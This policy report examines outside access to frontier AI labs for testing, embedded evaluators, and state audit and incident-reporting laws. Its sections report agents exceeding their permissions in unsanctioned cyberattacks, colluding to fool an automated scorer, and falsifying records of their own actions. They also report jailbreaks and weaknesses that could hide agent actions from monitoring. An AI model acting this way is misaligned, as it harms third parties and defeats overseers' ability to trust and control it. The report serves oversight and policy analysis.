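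## What outside testers can find with deeper access

Some serious flaws are visible only to testers who can read the model's private reasoning, try unreleased models or look through the company's records of past failures. A safe harbour protects testers who use the publicly available product, but it doesn't give them this deeper access, which the developer has to grant.

### Five levels of access

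Testers with the least access use the public product with all its safeguards. At the next level, they get a version with some safeguards switched off, usually the classifiers. They may also see the model's reasoning (the text it writes while working through a problem) or its internals (the numerical activity inside it as it runs). Some testers can use unreleased models. At the deepest level, testers can examine training data, code, monitoring logs and incident records, and question the staff who produced them.

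| Level | A flaw that testers can find there | What hides it from people with less access |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | A universal jailbreak | Nothing, since any customer can look for one |
| Safeguards switched off | An agent that attacks targets outside its task | Classifiers may block the attack before it gets anywhere |
| Reasoning and internals | A model that notices it may lack permission and carries on | Its actions alone could look like an honest misunderstanding |
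| Unreleased models | An internal research model that helps break into another company | Customers never use the model |
| Training and incident records | Monitoring that misses some of what agents do | The monitoring runs inside the company |

Testers often get a mix of these levels of access. A tester may be able to run an unreleased model but not see how the company trained it, or read a model's transcripts but not run it.

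Participants in a public bounty cannot find out how an internal research model behaves or whether a lab's monitoring works, because they have no access to either. A lab could in principle offer the public a model without safeguards, but that would give everyone the dangerous abilities the safeguards are meant to contain.

Outsiders can also apply to labs' researcher access programs, which typically offer free or cheaper use of models already on sale, but no deeper access than the public has. Anthropic's access tiers for verified security professionals go deeper by relaxing some cyber safeguards. In both cases, the company decides which applicants get in.

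### Specialists against the safeguards

Skilled testers still find many flaws in models with their safeguards on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave runs, examined four frontier models and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them by combining simple techniques that were already public.

The number of jailbreaks can exaggerate the number of underlying weaknesses. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a handful of weaknesses could produce hundreds of working combinations. It is more worrying that publicly known techniques were enough. The other two models evidently resisted the attacks better, which suggests that developers can stop many of them if they try.

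Governments also test safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements. Its biosecurity tests with the two companies in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, according to AISI. By the end of that year, its testers had found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, as DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports. (DSIT is the government department that runs AISI.)

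Several hours is a large improvement, but a skilled team can still do that work in a day. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Participants in Anthropic's bounties rarely found universal jailbreaks against its later classifiers, so specialists seem to find some that a paid crowd misses.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

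In September 2026, AISI published the results of its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes them. AISI gave the model a simulated security exercise, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and checked whether it attacked simulated targets outside the exercise's scope. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software to reach its users, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

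Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. In some cases, Astra had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who saw only its actions might have concluded that it had misread an ambiguous answer.

That ambiguous reply makes the 29.2% harder to interpret, because a person told to use her judgement might also think she had some freedom. When AISI tried stricter instructions that limited the exercise to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might attack more freely if it believed no real people were involved, or behave better if it suspected a test.

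Ordinary customers would probably never see this behaviour, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block it. It still matters because safeguards can fail, and developers switch some of them off for their own tests.

Testing models without safeguards also helps show how much an attacker would gain from a jailbreak. In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

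The comparison with Sol would help someone judge how severe a jailbreak is. A technique that fully jailbroke either Astra model would give attackers help that a jailbroken Sol could not, at least on this task. Such evidence might have narrowed the dispute over Fable 5.

Zero Energy shows much less about attacks on real organisations. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a setup error let the models start closer to the target than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

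### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders spend six days at the company studying what the agents had done. Two were employees of the evaluation non-profit METR, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. The three had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their raw reasoning.

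The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other shared ideas on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly wanted clues about how to fool the automated scorer. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented that check.

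These findings depended on the access. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no customer could have found the problem. The messages showed cooperation that a reader of one transcript might have missed. The reasoning showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the group.

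At least 20% of the agents also expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but they are a warning to anyone who plans to rely on such transcripts.

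METR acknowledges several weaknesses in the investigation. The investigators could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free API credits. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were also copies of Sol. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

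### Testing the monitoring

Developers monitor their agents for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring may be the only thing that alerts staff when an agent misbehaves inside a lab. Outsiders can't test the monitoring properly without seeing how it works.

METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to review its AI monitoring system, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they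 did not verify this.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Two labs are a small sample, but both reviews found problems within about three weeks, so other labs would probably benefit from the same exercise.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

These reviews were temporary. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outsider who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and Anthropic committed to the idea. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

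Anthropic had already shared some private material with METR. According to METR, Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a 2025 report on sabotage risks to review, along with an internal critique, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a similar review in 2026, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In both cases, METR was assessing an argument that Anthropic had already written.

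The arrangement announced on 15 October lets METR look for problems that Anthropic hasn't written about. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

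Only METR has this much access so far. Anthropic is building a three-tier access system, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier. SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR does.

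OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

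Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their questions include whether training rewards such behaviour and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. A bounty hunter could hardly demonstrate this kind of scheming from outside.

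Critics doubt that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise of "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of the pledge, though he hopes it is a step towards the full version. His criticism seems right on the wording alone, because an employee's access does not normally depend on the scope of a single evaluation.

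| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | A broad summary; they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, July–August | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied | A long report with OpenAI's redactions, and a statement on whether these hid anything important |
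| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow review | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions that it may criticise |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Internal resources that each evaluation needs | Public reports; Apollo may explain the limits of its access |

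By December 2026, the published results came mostly from the summer reviews. Apollo's four months run until at least mid-March 2027.

The companies choose the evaluators in all of these cases, but they don't always pay them. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for independent assessments of this kind, though it accepts free API credits. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which presumably expects a fee. A consultancy that hopes for more work from Anthropic would have a stronger reason to be lenient than an evaluator funded by other means.

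### Testing by invitation

An unpaid evaluator can still feel pressure, because it needs the company to invite it back. METR says in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but the footnote is good evidence that dependence on a lab's goodwill can influence a report without anyone making a threat.

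A company can also limit what an investigation finds by narrowing its scope. OpenAI set the dates the Hugging Face inquiry covered. The agreed scope left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court may reject that claim, but METR couldn't have tested it within the agreed scope.

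A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law for serious incidents. Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

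Evaluators who rely on voluntary access have some protections in the meantime. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and Apollo can publicly explain the conditions it worked under. A lab that cut off an evaluator's access after an unfavorable report would also attract a lot of attention. METR has proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, which would make it harder for managers to control what evaluators hear. These measures help readers judge how far to trust a report, but none of them can make a lab grant access.

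Developers sometimes give evaluators more access than they promised, out of goodwill. OpenAI offered the Hugging Face investigators two days. It then invited them back twice, first to resolve their questions about how it had assembled the data and let them run more experiments, and later to give them a much fuller set of transcripts.

### Short visits and small teams

On the first two visits, METR's investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones and covered nearly all the agents that had used the message board. If the work had ended after two days, METR would have drawn its conclusions from a much smaller sample, skewed toward agents that showed signs of involvement.

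Short tests can also underestimate what a model can do. AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. A visiting evaluator with two days could barely finish one such run, but could run several at once. Embedded evaluators should have much less trouble because they can repeat a test, follow up a strange result and wait for the next model.

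The number of qualified people is harder to increase. METR alone is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it provided most of the team for the Hugging Face inquiry. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

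Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they may not need to. If they read 300 transcripts chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of seeing a kind of misbehaviour that occurs in 1% of all transcripts, but only about a 3% chance of seeing one that occurs in one transcript in 10,000. A small team can therefore detect common problems fairly reliably but will usually miss rare ones, and a rare action by an agent could be disastrous.

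AI tools can read far more than people can, and METR says it could not have done the Hugging Face investigation in the available time without them. But the tools made errors in that investigation, which suggests using them to choose what people read first and having people also check a random sample, whatever the tools choose. AI companies could also train more human evaluators by starting them on narrow reviews. Anthropic's lowest tier could serve this purpose, since the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review.

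### Leaks and trade secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. The worry is fairly concrete in METR's case, because its staff now see confidential material at two direct competitors.

METR replies that it can separate this information internally. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, which limit who knows what. Companies also add precautions. In the summer monitoring review, the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI's rules for its new assessors also cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", presumably waiting times before an evaluator can take certain jobs.

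Such measures are a better way to reduce the risk than withholding the information, because a company's secrets may be what an evaluator needs to judge a danger. Anthropic does not share its model architecture with METR, but a change in architecture could matter a great deal for safety if, for example, it moved more of a model's reasoning out of text that people can read. METR might notice that the transcripts had become less informative but be unable to find out why.

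Redactions raise the same problem for the public. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed some information about how it had trained and used the internal model, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report to OpenAI. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But outside researchers can learn little from the report about how training produced such an agent.

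If a company and an evaluator disagree about what the evaluator may publish, the company could show the sensitive material to a second evaluator. The second evaluator could then confirm or reject the first one's conclusions without revealing the material. This would cost more, but it would give readers some assurance beyond one organisation's word.

### When the test does the damage

Evaluations of dangerous abilities can cause harm. The Hugging Face attack began during one. Later in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations, because someone had misconfigured an outside testing environment and left it connected to the internet. AISI and a private security tester reported similar incidents, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.

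AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for two cyber challenges. According to the technical report quoted by Willison, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, some aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of a software project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

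The developers themselves ran the tests that breached other organisations, so excluding outsiders would not have prevented the breaches. If companies stopped the tests altogether, they would discover the same behaviour only once customers were using their models. The breaches are a stronger argument for safer test environments, whoever runs the tests, than for letting fewer people run them.

AISI responded by restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can stop an agent as soon as it goes out of bounds. It is also reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model choosing to stay within bounds, according to SecurityBrief UK. That last principle is the most important, since the purpose of such a test may be to find out whether the model will make that choice.

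A drawback of stricter isolation is that a model may notice its surroundings are artificial. In another AISI experiment, an agent in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name and inferred who was running the experiment. Some tests may need the real internet for this reason, but most probably don't. The September test of GPT-6 Astra used only a simulation to study supply-chain attacks, the kind of behaviour that had reached real people in July. AISI also ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so although the setup error gave the models more access than intended and complicated the results, it exposed no real network.

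## Audits and incident reports required by law

A developer decides what its bug bounty covers, whether to invite an evaluator back and, to a large extent, what the public learns. Laws can remove some of these choices. California already requires reports of certain serious incidents, and Illinois will require large AI developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. But neither state requires developers to let outsiders test their models, and a dangerous jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone usually falls outside the reporting rules.

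### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It applies to companies that train a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The audit requirement covers only large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory that trained such a model but had little revenue would be exempt.

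From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Once a year, an auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under this part of the act, including the duty to follow its framework.

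Suppose the developer commits in its framework to having outside specialists look for universal jailbreaks before each release. The auditor would check that the specialists did the work and that managers saw the results before approving the release, but she would not have to try a jailbreak herself. If the developer committed only to considering outside testing, it could decide against it and still pass the audit.

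The auditor has a right to all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require her to work on its premises and may restrict her notes and copies. Evaluators accepted similar conditions at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI had invited them, whereas a developer that refused an auditor this access would break the law.

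The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed. Even officials who ask to see the report get only a redacted version under the act. The act does not expressly let the auditor say that a redaction hid something important, a right METR has under its agreement with Anthropic.

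Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the work may feel some of the pressure that METR described in its Hugging Face report. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that also hopes to sell the developer consulting services could serve as its auditor.

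### California vets auditors without requiring audits

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who assess AI systems. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending them, for instance for making false statements in audit reports.

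SB 813 does not require developers to hire such an organisation, or penalise those that decline. Designated organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in funding, but they need not report what they found at any company. A developer may still have a reason to volunteer, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

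The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A July 2025 version also let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The agency estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

Illinois therefore requires audits but doesn't license auditors. California will vet auditors, although it doesn't require audits, and its designation would be good evidence of the competence that Illinois demands. But California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois audits may start before California has designated any auditors.

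### Which incidents developers must report

California's frontier AI transparency act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It and the Illinois act define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of the following:

- harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes about
- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them
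- death or injury from loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a frontier model's parameters, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to death or injury.

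A developer that learned of an incident would have 72 hours to report it in Illinois and 15 days in California. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties apply to every company that trains a frontier model, but only large developers can be fined for ignoring them.

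New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

| Rule | Who is covered | What the developer must do, and when | Who receives the result | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
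|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Large developers | Hire an independent auditor every year | Attorney general and emergency management agency, with redactions | A summary and the redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois incident reports, from 2027 | All frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same two offices | A yearly anonymised report, from 2029 | The same, for large developers only |
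| California incident reports, from 2026 | All frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised report, from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | The state | Developers' safety frameworks | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
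| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models who sign it | Arrange outside evaluations, with exceptions; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The European AI Office | Summaries, where these help to limit risks | Fines under the EU AI Act |

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a difficult case under California's definition. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries, so only the deception clause could apply. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company's monitoring, and that the falsification did not make a catastrophe more likely. A regulator could reasonably disagree. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public might never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

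### A jailbreak with no known victim

Suppose a researcher emails a developer a universal jailbreak that makes its newest model give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Neither has any sign that an attacker has used it.

In California and Illinois, the developer does not have to report the jailbreak as a critical safety incident. Although the jailbreak reveals a catastrophic risk, it has caused no harm, and the model has not deceived its developer. The same is probably true in New York, whose law shares the other two states' formula for catastrophic risk, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*.

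Some other duties come closer to requiring developers to disclose jailbreaks. A large developer in California must already follow its own published framework, so if it promised there to tell the government about severe jailbreaks, it could face a fine for failing to do so. Anthropic has promised to report "significant" cyber jailbreaks, and such a promise would become enforceable if a company put it in its framework. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew of a universal jailbreak in its model could not announce that nobody had ever found one, but it could say nothing.

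When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. This favours disclosure of flaws that evaluators find before release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the technical document published with the model. Testers often developed these jailbreaks "within hours", according to the card as quoted in *Policy Pulse* (2026). If a stranger had found the same jailbreaks a week after the launch, OpenAI would not have had to publish a comparable document until its next release.

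The state laws are stricter than Anthropic's severity scale in one respect. On that scale, a jailbreak scores zero if widely available tools, including other AI models, offer the same help. The Illinois act and SB 53 exclude dangerous information only if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore could not dismiss weapons advice from its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same advice.

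The researcher could also report the jailbreak to the state herself. Both states must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but officials do not have to review those reports, and her jailbreak would not meet the definition of such an incident. If she found it through a bounty, her NDA might forbid her to report it. Both laws bar developers from using contracts to stop employees who handle safety incidents from warning officials about a substantial danger, but they do not give bounty participants or other outside researchers the same protection.

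Both laws also require every frontier developer to publish, with each new model, a way for people to contact it. This requirement does not guarantee that a researcher who contacts the developer will get a reply.

European rules are the most likely to lead a developer to report a jailbreak. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice agree to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, but these don't include a jailbreak that has harmed no one. Signatories also send the office a report explaining why they consider each model's risks acceptable, and they must update it if they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could easily undermine a justification that relied on the model's safeguards. The developer would judge this first, so it would have some room to decide that nothing important had changed.

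The code also has stricter testing requirements than the state laws. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but developers use the code to show compliance with the EU AI Act, under which fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

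### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It can't be enforced in court, so a company that skipped the promised audit would risk embarrassment rather than the fine it could face in Illinois.

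The accord also can't replace the Illinois audit, because it is voluntary. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own act only if that rule requires independent audits at least roughly as strict. State law could still make the accord more meaningful. If a large developer falsely claimed to have appointed the auditor, California or Illinois might treat the claim as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk and seek a penalty.

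### Would audits catch real flaws?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is accurate, but the auditor mostly checks whether a developer followed a framework it wrote itself. A strict framework gives the auditor more chances to find a violation, so the developer has a reason to keep the framework vague.

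Checking whether a developer follows its own framework can still catch serious failures. If the framework stated that software monitors every internal agent, and one team had switched the monitoring off, an auditor with access to the records could discover this, unlike a bounty hunter. But the auditor would be less likely to find weaknesses in monitoring that was running as described. METR and Redwood found weaknesses of this kind at OpenAI because they were looking for ways past the system. Illinois could help auditors find such weaknesses by requiring them to commission an attack on a sample of the safeguards each year.

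Qualified auditors may be scarce, since few people understand both frontier models and formal auditing. But Illinois will probably need only a handful of audits a year, because few companies are large enough to qualify. The act also lets an auditor contract with specialists, so an accounting firm could combine its staff with a few experts in model safety. Independence may be the harder problem. METR knows Anthropic's safety practices unusually well, but as an auditor it might have to judge arrangements in which its own employees take part.

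Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.4% of that revenue on it, and the biggest companies would spend a far smaller share. Large developers, a small group, must also split the state's costs of running the Illinois act. The penalties are weak for a first violation, because a developer that skipped its first audit would risk at most $1 million, half the price of the audit in this example. The $3 million limit for later violations would remove that saving, and most large companies would presumably want to avoid the publicity.

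### Reasons not to write things down

Companies may respond to audits and reporting duties by recording fewer flaws. To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. An internal memo that describes a jailbreak six months before an attack makes this much easier to prove. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to test less, describe findings vaguely, or send findings to the legal department so that the company can claim privilege. Even METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic cannot see privileged material.

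Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and the victims would have a 30% chance of winning full compensation without a written record of the flaw and a 60% chance with one. If the company neither records nor fixes the flaw, its expected cost is $3 million (0.01 × 0.3 × $1 billion). If it records the flaw and its engineers halve the chance of harm, the expected cost is still $3 million (0.005 × 0.6 × $1 billion). Recording and repairing the flaw therefore lowers the company's expected legal costs only if the repair cuts the chance of harm by more than half. A software patch usually does, but a classifier adjustment that blocks one version of a jailbreak may not.

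The state laws do little to change this incentive. Illinois does not let victims sue for violations of the act itself, but they can still sue under other laws. The exemption from public-records requests keeps incident reports from journalists, but it would not normally stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy. Illinois also requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

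This objection can be partly answered. Ignorance is a risky defence, because a court may decide that a careful company would have run the test. A clean audit can also help a defendant, an idea reflected in SB 813. Reports from outsiders further weaken the incentive to avoid testing, because the researcher has her own dated copy, and ignoring a report would look worse in court than acting on it. An open reporting channel therefore makes deliberate ignorance harder, as long as someone reads the reports.

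Legislatures could also limit how courts use safety records. In the United States, people who sue over a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, although they can use the underlying facts. Similar protection for AI audits would let auditors write more candidly, but it would also make some victims' cases harder to prove. It would therefore be better to protect the auditor's conclusions than the company's own test results.

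### Federal proposals after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and several lawmakers are preparing AI bills for the session that starts in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The new version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

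Other proposals are at an earlier stage. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response. The caucus would rely on members' contacts in industry and government, so it could ask a developer for records but would have no power of its own to demand them.

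Trahan's bill would override only less strict state laws, so the Illinois audits would probably survive. A developer could not easily replace them with the federal audit. Illinois accepts a substitute only if it covers the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting, and an audit confined to recursive self-improvement would leave out much of this. The bill will also need some Republican support. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and their majorities in both houses are too small to override a presidential veto.
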